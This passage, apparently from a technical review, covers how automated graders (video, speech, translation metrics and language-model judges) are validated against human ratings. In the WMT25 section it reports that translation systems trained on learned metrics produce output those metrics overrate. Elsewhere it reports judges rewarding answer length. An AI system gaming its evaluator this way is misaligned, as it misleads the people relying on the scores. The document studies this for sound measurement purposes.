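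The graders improved between the two trials, but the trials also differed in purpose, clips and statistics, so it is hard to tell how much of the clearer result came from better graders.

In later rounds PSNR was the official minimum standard. VQEG's *Multimedia Phase I*, which covers a 2008 trial of video for small screens, reports that the ITU standardised some graders that used the original video or a summary of it. The ITU rejected graders that used only the processed video because they performed too poorly. VQEG's *Reduced Reference and No Reference Television* reports that all graders using only the processed video were withdrawn from the 2009 television trial.

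### Telephone speech

The ITU used a similar procedure for telephone speech. Rix, Beerends and colleagues (2001) combined two earlier measures into *perceptual evaluation of speech quality* (PESQ), which uses a model of hearing to compare a degraded recording with the original. Its correlation with mean opinion scores averaged 0.935 both on 22 listening experiments that the developers already knew and on eight that they had not seen during development.

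This is good evidence that the developers had not overfitted PESQ to the known experiments, but it does not extend to problems that neither group of experiments covered. For example, PESQ does not measure the effects of delay or echo on a conversation, because people in a listening test only listen. Researchers also fitted a separate curve to each experiment before calculating the correlation. This is reasonable, since different panels use the rating scale differently, but a correlation of 0.935 therefore doesn't guarantee that PESQ will accurately predict a new panel's scores.

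PESQ's successor, *perceptual objective listening quality analysis* (POLQA), became an ITU standard in 2011. It came out of a competition in which the ITU chose entries from three companies and research institutes, OPTICOM, SwissQual and TNO, which then merged them into one grader. The main statistic for speech graders of this generation ignores errors smaller than the uncertainty in the ratings:

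rmse\* = √{Σ [max(0, |yᵢ − xᵢ| − cᵢ)]² / (N − d)}

Here yᵢ is the mean rating of a condition, xᵢ the grader's prediction, cᵢ the half-width of the 95% confidence interval around the mean rating, N the number of conditions and d the number of coefficients in the fitted curve. If listeners give a mean rating of 3.4 ± 0.2, a prediction of 3.55 counts as no error and a prediction of 3.8 counts as an error of 0.2. Small random errors in the ratings therefore don't count against the grader. But confidence intervals are wider when fewer people rate each condition, so the same grader gets a better rmse\* with a smaller panel.

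A grader made by merging the winners of a competition also needs to be validated on new data, because the blind results apply only to the separate entries.

### Intelligibility measures on unfamiliar data

*An Evaluation of Intrusive Instrumental Intelligibility Metrics* (Van Kuyk, Kleijn and Hendriks, 2018) compared STOI, the intelligibility measure from the last section, with 11 others on data from 11 listening tests. The tests covered three languages and many kinds of noise, echo and speech processing. The ratings already existed, so this was not a blind trial, but the researchers recorded which data each measure's developers had used.

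The average correlation was 0.92 on data the developers had used and 0.76 on data they had not. STOI's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.80, so with a straight-line fit, the share of variation in listeners' scores that it left unexplained rose from 6% to 36%.

Tuning accounts for only part of this drop. STOI's developers designed it for noise reduction and similar processing, but much of the new data included other problems, such as echo, which blurs the timing of speech. Van Kuyk and colleagues say the results show the danger of using a measure outside its intended domain. They suggest collecting data on more kinds of distortion rather than more data on a single kind. HASPI, whose developers had used six kinds of distortion, did best on unfamiliar data, with a correlation of 0.89.

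HASPI had an advantage because its weights were fitted separately to each dataset, but replacing them with two equal weights lowered its overall average only from 0.89 to 0.88. SIIB had the highest overall average, 0.92, but it was the researchers' own measure, and they acknowledge that its developers had access to all the data. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on new recordings.

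In one experiment, they changed STOI to remove the overlap in information between frequency bands. The new version did much better than the original on three datasets with echo, fluctuating noise or competing talkers, and its overall average was 0.88. But it did worse on the two datasets that had been used to tune STOI, so someone with only those two would have rejected the change.

The researchers also merged datasets from similar experiments. STOI predicted intelligibility consistently within each experiment, but the merged data formed separate clusters, so a STOI score of 0.5 could correspond to different levels of intelligibility for different kinds of processing. An engineer could use STOI to compare two versions of one noise-reduction program, but not to compare that program with a different kind of speech processing.

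### Building items on which two graders disagree

Most items in an ordinary trial do little to separate good graders, because the graders give them similar scores. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum Differentiation (MAD) Competition*, proposed building items on which two graders disagree as much as possible. For two measures of picture quality, A and B, the procedure is:

1. Start with a photograph and add some distortion.
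2. Change the distorted picture step by step to raise B's score as far as possible, while keeping A's score constant.
3. Go back to the same distorted picture and lower B's score as far as possible, again keeping A's score constant.
4. Show people both results and ask which looks better.
5. Repeat the procedure with A and B exchanged.

If people see a large difference between two pictures that A scores the same, A fails to measure something important. If they prefer the picture that B scores higher, this also supports B. Wang and Simoncelli used the method to compare mean squared error, the basis of PSNR, with structural similarity (SSIM). They found that pictures with the same mean squared error could differ greatly in visible quality.

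A few well-chosen pairs can therefore reveal a failure that hundreds of ordinary pictures might miss. They cannot show how often that failure would matter, because the search may produce pictures unlike those from a camera or compression program. The search also needs a grader whose score changes smoothly with the pixels. Ma and colleagues (2016) avoided both problems in *Group MAD Competition* by picking pairs from a large collection of existing pictures. The same approach would work for two judge prompts if researchers graded many answers with both, then asked people about the answers on which the verdicts differed most.

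### Tuning and testing translation graders

Translation researchers call an automated grader a *metric*. Many metrics compare a machine translation with a *reference*, a translation that usually comes from a professional translator. One of the first with parameters tuned to human ratings was METEOR. Lavie and Agarwal (2007) defined it as

score = F × [1 − γ(c/m)^β]

F = PR / [αP + (1 − α)R]

P is the share of the machine translation's words that match the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that the machine translation matches. There are m matched words, which form c unbroken runs. A translation with the right words in a scrambled order has many short runs, so it receives a larger penalty.

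The original settings were α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 0.5. Lavie and Agarwal tuned them for the best agreement with human ratings of English translations and got 0.81, 0.83 and 0.28. Suppose a translation and its reference both have ten words, of which eight match. With the original settings, the score is 0.80 if the matched words form one run and 0.75 if they form four. With the tuned settings, the scores are 0.76 and 0.67, so word order matters more. Tuning to ratings of fluency led to a heavier penalty for broken order than tuning to ratings of how much meaning the translation preserved.

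The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly trial of such graders. Its organisers collect new translations from many systems and have people rate them. Developers submit their graders' scores without knowing the ratings. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 graders on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each pair.

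For ranking systems, they used *soft pairwise accuracy*. This takes each pair of translation systems and asks how confidently the ratings, and then the grader's scores, show that the first is better. If these two confidences are expressed as p-values pₕ and p_g,

soft pairwise accuracy = average of (1 − |pₕ − p_g|) over all pairs of systems

If the human ratings give a p-value of 0.02 and the grader's scores give 0.30, that pair contributes 0.72. A grader therefore loses little for ranking two systems in the opposite order from the human ratings when people could hardly tell the systems apart.

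For individual items, the organisers compared translations of the same source text and counted how often the grader and the rater preferred the same one or both called it a tie. They used the new ratings to choose, for each grader, how small a difference counts as a tie. Like the fitted curves in the video trials, this is a small adjustment that a user without human ratings could not make.

### Outliers and the choice of raters

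Earlier WMT trials ranked graders mainly by Pearson correlation. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that a few very bad translation systems could make this correlation misleadingly high, because almost any grader can recognise such a system and a single outlier can dominate the calculation.

Suppose a grader's scores for ten similar systems have no correlation at all with the human ratings. Now add an eleventh system that is D standard deviations worse than the others' average on both scales. The correlation across all 11 systems becomes

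r = D² / (D² + 11)

The correlation is 0.69 for D = 5 and 0.90 for D = 10, although the grader still cannot tell the ten good systems apart. Mathur and colleagues identified outliers by their distance from the median and recalculated the correlations without them. Some fell substantially, including those of BLEU, an old and popular metric that counts short word sequences shared with the reference. They recommended judging metrics by their decisions on pairs of systems, and counting wrongly accepted differences separately from wrongly rejected ones. Lavie and colleagues' pairwise measure follows the same general idea.

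The choice of raters can matter even more. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-rate the best systems from the 2020 trial in two language pairs. The translators saw whole documents and marked each error by type and severity, a method called *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM). Their ranking differed substantially from the one based on WMT's crowdworkers, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automated metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowdworkers did.

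If the professionals were right, anyone who chose a metric by its agreement with the crowdworkers would therefore have penalised some metrics for scoring translations correctly. Freitag and colleagues had good reasons to trust the professionals, who had more training, more context and a more detailed procedure. But these all changed at once, so it is difficult to know which mattered most.

Professional methods can also produce different rankings when systems are close. *Error span annotation* (ESA), a cheaper method, asks people to mark errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. In one set of annotations in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), with three annotators per item, Dubformer had a higher overall score than Claude 3.5 (75.9 to 74.5). A score calculated from errors, where lower is better, reversed the order, with 7.84 for Claude 3.5 and 7.99 for Dubformer.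 Both systems ranked above the human reference under both methods, so the disagreement affects only the choice between these two close systems.

### The 2025 translation trial

The best grader in the 2025 trial depended on whether the aim was to rank systems or individual translations. These are some of the results for the 14 language pairs with references:

| Grader | How it works | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one text |
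|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model with a simple prompt | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model that also sees the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Language model with a simple prompt | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Letter sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Model trained on past ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
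| Sentinel-cand | Sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The two Sentinel graders are controls that lack information any real grader would need. Sentinel-src gives all translations of a text the same score, so it can only be right about ties. Sentinel-cand scores translations without the source text, so it cannot check their accuracy, yet it did slightly better than GPT-4.1 on individual translations. This suggests that the item-level results depend considerably on fluency and style.

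The organisers gave all 12 general-purpose language models the same prompt, so the results cover only one configuration of each model. TASER-Ref, which used OpenAI's o3 model with a more elaborate procedure and a reference translation, was near the top at judging translation systems and much better than GPT-4.1 at judging individual translations.

Lavie and colleagues were surprised that old metrics such as chrF did well. The source texts were fewer, longer and harder than in previous years, but the researchers did not establish which change was responsible. Replacing soft pairwise accuracy with a plain count of correctly ordered pairs made almost no difference.

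The organisers found one reason why metrics trained on past ratings did poorly. Developers of some translation systems had used these metrics in training, which taught the systems to produce translations that the metrics overrate. When the organisers removed the systems likely to have been trained this way, COMET-22's accuracy in ranking systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns of a similar bias towards systems that use metrics to choose among several candidate translations, and treats the later human ranking as the official one. A metric that agrees well with people when someone selects it can therefore agree less well once developers optimise for it.

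Metrics that compare words or meaning with a reference also depended on the quality of that reference. Their accuracy in ranking systems was about 0.15 lower in languages where human raters had placed the reference well down the ranking than in those where it came first. Several language models that did not use references did better in the languages with poor references. A user with unreliable references should give more weight to graders that do not use them than the overall averages would justify.

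### Human evaluators scored as metrics

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, added human evaluators to WMT comparisons and scored them as if they were metrics. The best automated metrics often ranked level with the humans or higher. The researchers give several reasons not to conclude that metrics now evaluate translations as well as people do, and they ask whether the field can still measure improvements. If a careful human evaluator ranks below several metrics, differences among those metrics may reflect the habits of the reference raters as much as the quality of the translations.

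Lavie and colleagues made a similar comparison for very bad translations, which they defined as those that the first annotator scored below 10 out of 100. They measured how well a second annotator and each grader identified them, using *F1*, which is high only if a grader finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms:

| Language | Second annotator | Best automated grader |
|---|---|---|
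| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% |

In the first three languages, some systems produced the wrong language, dialect or script, such as standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. People noticed this much more reliably than the graders did. Comparing people with the best of more than 40 graders favours the graders, which makes the human lead more convincing. It also means that the graders' small leads in Icelandic and Russian are weak evidence that any of them is better than a person.

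### Choosing settings for an unknown test

WMT26 (2026) added a task in which graders must identify error-free translations. The organisers also switched to a rating method in which people evaluate several translations at once, as *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes. Developers therefore had to choose settings using a different kind of rating from the one that would decide the result.

Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe how they chose a model, a prompt and a threshold for this trial. They first compared prompts and models on older ratings by the probability that a good translation would score higher than a bad one, which does not depend on the threshold. Several combinations did about equally well, so they plotted each one's agreement with the ratings against the threshold. They preferred a curve with a broad peak to one with a slightly higher but narrower peak, because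 the best threshold might shift under the new rating method. They chose the cheapest of the remaining candidates, GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off and a prompt that asks for a score without a list of errors.

This rule accepts slightly lower agreement on the old data to reduce the risk on new data, which makes sense when the highest agreement is partly luck. It cannot protect against every change. Garland and Berger had human ratings for only two language pairs, and the trial covered 21. For Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, they made a test set by damaging 1,000 of 2,000 texts with missing words, stray punctuation and similar errors. A grader that detects such damage may still miss a fluent mistranslation. They could not tell whether a newer model would handle the rarest languages better, so they submitted a second version that used a newer model for three of them. They point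 out that a company choosing a grader for its own translations can avoid most of this guesswork by testing it on the languages and texts the company handles.

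## Searches over the settings of language-model judges

Garland and Berger had to choose a model, a prompt and a threshold for one translation trial. Judges of chatbot answers have many more settings, and there is no physical theory to narrow the search, as there was for loudness meters. In the first years of language-model judges, researchers chose most settings by hand and used human ratings mainly to check the result.

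### Early checks against human preferences

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether GPT-4 could replace people in comparing chatbots. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers. These are the rates of agreement for the first part of each question:

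| | GPT-4 and one person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |

Both columns compare one verdict with one person's verdict, so pooling human votes does not raise GPT-4's figure here. The 85% still overstates GPT-4's agreement with people because it leaves out ties, which include pairs where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was switched. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so the overall figure depends heavily on which chatbots are in the sample. For the second part of the questions, with ties included, two people agreed 67% of the time, and GPT-4 and a person agreed 66% of the time.

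Zheng and colleagues also tried a few settings one at a time. GPT-4 accepted a wrong mathematics answer in 14 of 20 verdicts with the default prompt, 6 of 20 when it had to solve the problem first, and 3 of 20 when it saw a solution it had written separately. Twenty verdicts are enough to show that the default prompt was worse than the other two settings, but not to show which of those two was better.

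The best-known early correction concerned length. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Its designers had left length uncontrolled because people showed a similar preference for long answers, but developers could then raise their scores by making chatbots wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

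log-odds of winning = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ

Here θₘ and θ_b describe the general quality of the chatbot and the baseline, d is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of d. The last term allows for the difficulty of instruction x. To correct the score, they set d to zero and recalculated the probability of winning. For example, if length adds 0.5 to the log-odds on some instruction, removing its effect lowers a 60% chance of winning to 48%.

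The correction raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the gain, just short of the usual standard of significance. Their direct test of the correction gives stronger support. When they told one GPT-4 model to be brief or detailed, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it.

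However, some long answers win because they contain more useful information, and the regression removes that advantage too. Chatbot Arena's voters may also reward length, which Dubois and colleagues acknowledge by calling the Arena's ranking a "silver standard". The higher correlation suggests only that the judge rewarded length more than the voters did.

### A search over 4,480 configurations

Later judges often differed from earlier ones in model, prompt and test questions all at once, so nobody could tell which change had helped. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, varied the settings systematically. Their judges compared two chatbot answers, and the search covered every combination of:

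- seven freely downloadable models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, from 7 to about 70 billion parameters
- four temperatures from 0 to 1 (temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words)
- one order of the two answers, or the average of both orders
- 80 prompts

Each prompt combined one of five output formats with four yes-or-no choices. The judge could name the better answer, place the pair on a five-step scale, score both answers from 0 to 10, give one number for its preference, or score the answers on five criteria. The four choices were whether to include an example, request the judge's own answer to the question, request an explanation, and require JSON, a structured text format. This gives 5 × 2⁴ = 80 prompts and 80 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 4,480 configurations.

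The human ratings were votes from Chatbot Arena. Salinas and colleagues kept 6,548 comparisons with specific, fairly demanding instructions, used 3,548 for the search and held out 3,000. The search had three rounds:

| Round | Configurations | Comparisons marked by each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,480 | 400 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 400 | 3,548 |

After each of the first two rounds, they sorted the configurations into groups by accuracy and cost. The top group contained those that no other configuration beat on one measure without doing worse on the other. They removed this group and repeated the process on the remaining configurations. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a configuration's agreement is about 2.5 percentage points, so keeping more than a quarter of the configurations after round 1 gave good ones some protection against being eliminated by chance.

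The search took 4.65 million judgements and cost about $2,100. Salinas and colleagues estimate that it would have cost over $2 million to test every configuration in the usual way, by having each judge rank 20 chatbots on a benchmark such as AlpacaEval. Most of the saving comes from using cheaper models. The usual method would need 72 million judgements, about 15 times as many, but the estimate is also based on a price of about 3 cents per judgement, compared with a twentieth of a cent in the search. With the same cheap models, the usual method would cost about $34,000.

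To see which settings helped, Salinas and colleagues counted how often each one appeared among the 100 configurations with the highest agreement in round 1, separately for small and large models. The choice of model mattered most, and larger models generally did better. The output format mattered almost as much, and giving each of the two answers its own score worked best. Averaging over both orders of the answers and using a low temperature also helped. Including an example helped large models but hurt small ones. Asking for an explanation or for the judge's own answer lowered agreement, and using JSON made little difference.

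These counts show the direction of an effect better than its size. A setting that adds half a point to every configuration could dominate the top 100 if the best configurations have similar scores. Asking for the judge's own answer did harm here, whereas solving the problem first helped GPT-4 in the mathematics test on MT-Bench. These results may not conflict, because a judge of mathematics needs the right answer, while a judge of Arena votes has to predict which of two answers a user liked.

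Prompts that worked well for one large model tended to work well for other large models, and the same was true among small models. Prompts carried over less well between large and small models, so one chosen on a small model to save money may not suit a large judge.

### Agreement on items or on rankings

Salinas and colleagues selected configurations by item-level agreement, although many users want a judge in order to rank chatbots. Their reason was statistical. They gave six sizes of Qwen2.5 the same prompt and 6,500 judgements each. The results for the two largest, with standard deviations, were:

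| Judge | System-level correlation | Item-level agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 0.90 ± 0.05 | 0.48 ± 0.006 |
| 72 billion parameters | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.006 |

Item-level agreement separates the two judges, but system-level correlation does not. Each of the 6,500 judgements can be checked against a vote, whereas together they produce only one ranking of 26 chatbots. System-level correlation also tends to rise as a judge marks more instructions, so results from rounds of different sizes would not be comparable.

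The held-out tests show the disadvantage of this choice. For each of three size classes, Salinas and colleagues took the configuration with the highest agreement in the search:

| Grader | Agreement with 3,000 held-out votes | Correlation with Arena's ranking of 20 chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.33 | – |
| Always the longer answer | 0.42 | 0.50 ± 0.21 |
| Small judge | 0.45 | 0.81 ± 0.10 |
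| Medium judge | 0.47 | 0.93 ± 0.05 |
| Large judge | 0.49 | 0.86 ± 0.09 |

The large judge agreed with more votes, but the medium judge produced the better ranking. The correlations have wide error margins, and a different set of 20 chatbots could easily reverse the order. On another collection of human comparisons, the medium judge also led on item-level agreement, by 0.78 to 0.76. These results give someone building a leaderboard no good reason to prefer the large judge, even though it ranked first in the search. To limit expense, they could use item-level agreement to reduce thousands of configurations to a handful, then spend the remaining budget on ranking chatbots with those.

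GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench leaves out ties, so it can make an agreement of 0.49 look worse than it is. With ties included, Zheng and colleagues found 64% agreement between GPT-4 and Arena voters in 2023. The later comparisons were probably harder to judge, because Salinas and colleagues had removed the easier instructions and Zheng's sample included some very weak chatbots. Each comparison also had a single vote, so the highest achievable agreement is well below 1.

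Even so, always picking the longer answer beats chance by 9 points, compared with 16 for the large judge. This rule almost never declares a tie. If 30% of the votes were ties, for instance, it could score at most 0.70, and its score of 0.42 would mean that it picked the winner in 60% of the other comparisons. A judge may therefore agree with Arena votes partly because it rewards length. Salinas and colleagues warn that their method may worsen such biases because it selects only for agreement and cost.

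### Automatic prompt writing

A fixed menu of prompts can only find combinations that someone has thought of. It also grows quickly. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *HPSS*, combined eight features of a prompt, including the scoring scale, the number of examples, the source of the criteria and the order of the sections, which gave 12,960 possible prompts. Instead of testing them all, they started with the MT-Bench prompt, changed one feature at a time, and estimated how much each option helped. The search then kept a small group of the best prompts and repeatedly altered them, favouring changes with a high value of

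B = A_new − A_old + λ√(ln t / M)

A_new and A_old are the estimated benefits of the new and old options, t is the number of search steps so far, and M is how often the new option has appeared. λ sets the weight of the last term, which favours options the search has rarely tried, since an early estimate may be too low by chance.

Wen and colleagues ran the search on half of the human ratings and tested the best prompt on the other half. Across four kinds of text, the correlation with human ratings was on average 29.4% higher than with the MT-Bench prompt, a relative gain such as a rise from 0.40 to 0.52. The search optimised a separate prompt for each criterion, such as coherence, so a user with five criteria needs human ratings on all five.

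Other methods write new instructions. Human raters usually record a score without their reasons, and many rubrics are vague about what separates a 2 from a 3. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, used a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, to fill this gap:

1. The model rates each item 16 times and writes out its reasoning each time.
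2. The researchers keep the first attempt whose rating matches the human one.
3. A language model turns a sample of the matching attempts into step-by-step instructions.
4. It also extracts short criticisms from them, such as a complaint about an incoherent plot, and uses the most typical ones to write a fuller description of each score.

They tested the new rubrics on eight rating tasks with four judges: GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. The average Kendall's tau between judge and human ratings rose from 0.316 to 0.361. Agreement among the judges, measured by a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.580 to 0.621.

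The gain is modest. In the datasets with several ratings per item, it applies only to items on which the raters roughly agreed, because Zhang and colleagues dropped the others. There is also little reason to think the method recovers the raters' reasoning, because a model guessing at random on a five-point scale would have a 97% chance of matching the human rating at least once in 16 attempts. The rubrics can still be useful, since the test on held-out items doesn't depend on how the rubrics were produced.

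For ratings of how engaging a story is, the new rubric raised agreement with people from 0.303 to 0.380 but lowered agreement among the judges from 0.883 to 0.810. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original rubric was vague and had encouraged the same bias in all four judges. If so, a user who judged the rubrics by how well several models agreed would have kept the worse one.

Human ratings for this kind of tuning are often very scarce. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used an automatic method to choose examples for the judge's prompt from 20 rated answers, and alignment with the human scores on ten other answers rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The scores could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so little more than one half-point correction per criterion across the ten answers would produce a rise of this size.

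### Changes in what the judge has to mark

A prompt that fits one set of ratings closely may fail when the items change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, compared five automatic methods for revising a judge's prompt, using conversations between customers and shopping chatbots that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Two of the methods developed new instructions or rules, one rewrote only the rubric, and two searched for helpful examples. The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and an open version of Gemma 4. Each method could revise the prompt up to six times in a stream of 500 items.

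No method was best for both judges. The researchers tested 23 versions and combinations of the methods, and only two, both of which rewrote the rubric, offered one of the best trade-offs between error and computation for both judges. Some of the combinations that used the most computation did worse than ones that used little. Each version or combination had only three runs, so the results are more useful for ruling out poor choices than for identifying the best one.

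Kleinkop and colleagues then changed the mix of good and bad conversations after item 214. These are median reductions in error, compared with the original prompt, in streams where low-rated conversations came first:

| Method and judge | Just before the change | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric rewriting, GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | −12% | 25% |
| New rules and examples, Gemma 4 | 59% | 31% | 51% |
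| Choice of examples, Gemma 4 | 40% | 40% | 32% |

The rewritten rubric more than halved the error at first, but did worse than no tuning after the mix changed. The chosen examples helped less at first but lost almost none of that benefit. Later revisions restored much of the benefit for the methods that had lost it. Revising the prompt as soon as recent errors became too large worked better than revising it on a fixed schedule, lowering the rubric method's average error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47 points. However, the experiment provided a human rating for every conversation immediately. A company that uses a judge to avoid collecting ratings would notice the change later, if at all.

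The same problem can arise when the systems under test improve. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a judge of short stories that had agreed strongly with people when researchers first validated it. On stories by newer models, the judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs (59 of 60), while people did so 55.2% of the time. The original validation did not reveal this disagreement because it included no comparisons between stories of this kind.

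### Reasoning models as judges

Salinas and colleagues warned that new abilities such as reasoning could overturn their conclusions. Their finding that explanations hurt applies to ordinary models asked for an explanation. It doesn't show whether models trained to reason at length make good judges.

Early evidence favoured reasoning models as judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared them with non-reasoning models that were given extra help, such as examples and rubrics. The reasoning models were still more accurate and less affected by irrelevant features of the answers. On a multilingual test, they scored 84.5, compared with 75.6 for the non-reasoning models.

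The benefit of reasoning depends on the model, however. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning, and found that the larger ones had less room to improve because they already judged better without it. *Multi-Crit* (2025) found a similar pattern in judges of images and text. Reasoning clearly helped models with 8 billion parameters. At around 30 billion, it made no significant difference to one model, and made another better at judging reasoning tasks but slightly worse at judging open-ended answers.

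How long the model reasons is a separate setting, which *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested on pass-or-fail verdicts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, about four times as much reasoning raised the cost of marking 200 proofs from $7.07 to $28.61. It changed ten verdicts, but the changes cancelled out and agreement stayed at 84%. With only 200 proofs, the test could have missed a true gain of up to about three points. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, moving from the least to the most reasoning raised agreement from 72% to 84%.

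What the judge can see also matters. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students and three language models whether answers to 40 mathematics problems were correct. When the models saw only the final answer, a short period of reasoning raised their average accuracy from 55% to 85% and their kappa with the students from 0.07 to 0.48. When they also saw a written justification, reasoning raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.8%, but kappa fell slightly, from 0.501 to 0.488.

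Zhu and colleagues therefore chose the version without reasoning for judging justified answers. This made sense because they wanted the models to stand in for human readers, who can be misled. But a difference of 0.013 in kappa on 40 problems is much too small to matter, and the other version would have been the better choice for anyone who wanted the answers marked correctly.

### Which findings hold for current models

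*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the largest retest of judge settings so far. It used ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The first part combined each model with four scoring scales and three levels of prompt detail, making 120 configurations. Each configuration rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7.

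Most configurations did well, and their average scores differed from the human average by 0.11 points after conversion to the seven-point scale. For sentiment, the prompt's level of detail hardly mattered, and the average alpha between judge and human scores was 0.963 or 0.964 at every level. For toxicity, on which people agreed less, alpha rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.941 with the longest.

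The scoring scale could cause larger errors. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because zero suggests "neutral" instead of a midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Finer scales, from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, gave slightly smaller errors than seven-point ones. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the best agreement on a scale from 0 to 5, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not test. The best scale probably depends on the task and the model, so the choice of scale is worth including in a search.

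In the second part, 60 configurations were given the correct answers to very difficult questions and marked 600 responses as correct or incorrect. They were 96.5% accurate on average, and using less reasoning didn't lower this. Longer prompts barely changed accuracy but made judges stricter. With the shortest prompt, 81% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted, compared with 52% with the longest. At average accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors in 600, so it would accept about 17 wrong answers with the shortest prompt and about 11 with the longest. Percent agreement would barely show this change.

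The accuracy figures need some caution because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the configurations agreed on it, and checked only the remaining 47 answers by hand. A mistake that nearly all the judges shared would therefore count as correct. Comparing an answer with a known solution is easier than judging without one, which may be why extra reasoning did not help.

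The newer studies retest some of the 2025 findings but not others:

| Finding of Salinas and colleagues | Evidence from newer models |
|---|---|
| The model matters most | Vaugrante and Hagendorff found this for marking answers, but the scale shifted toxicity scores more than the model did |
| Low temperature helps | *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* found little effect between 0.1 and 1.0 in a Llama and a Gemini model |
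| An example helps large models | Longer prompts with examples helped on toxicity but not on sentiment; nobody tested the examples separately |
| Asking for an explanation hurts | No direct retest; built-in reasoning helps some judges and makes little difference to others |
| Scoring both answers and averaging both orders help | No retest, because the judges in the newer studies of settings marked one item at a time |

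The results for temperature do not necessarily conflict, because low temperatures could be common among the top 100 configurations even if temperature had only a small effect on agreement. In the retest, five different models came first for sentiment and six for toxicity, depending on the prompt and the scale. GLM-5.3 was the best toxicity judge in four of the 12 combinations and ninth out of ten in two others. Testing several models with a single prompt may therefore pick the model that happens to suit that prompt. Averaging the scores of three different models is a simple safeguard and reduced the deviation from human scores by more than a third.

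### Consistent judges that disagree with people

The configuration with the most consistent verdicts can be found without human ratings, but it may not be the most accurate. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that with three examples in GPT-4's prompt, 77.5% of its verdicts stayed the same when the answers were reordered, up from 65% without examples. They still kept the prompt without examples, partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

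In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models that run on a local computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the mean human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
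| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

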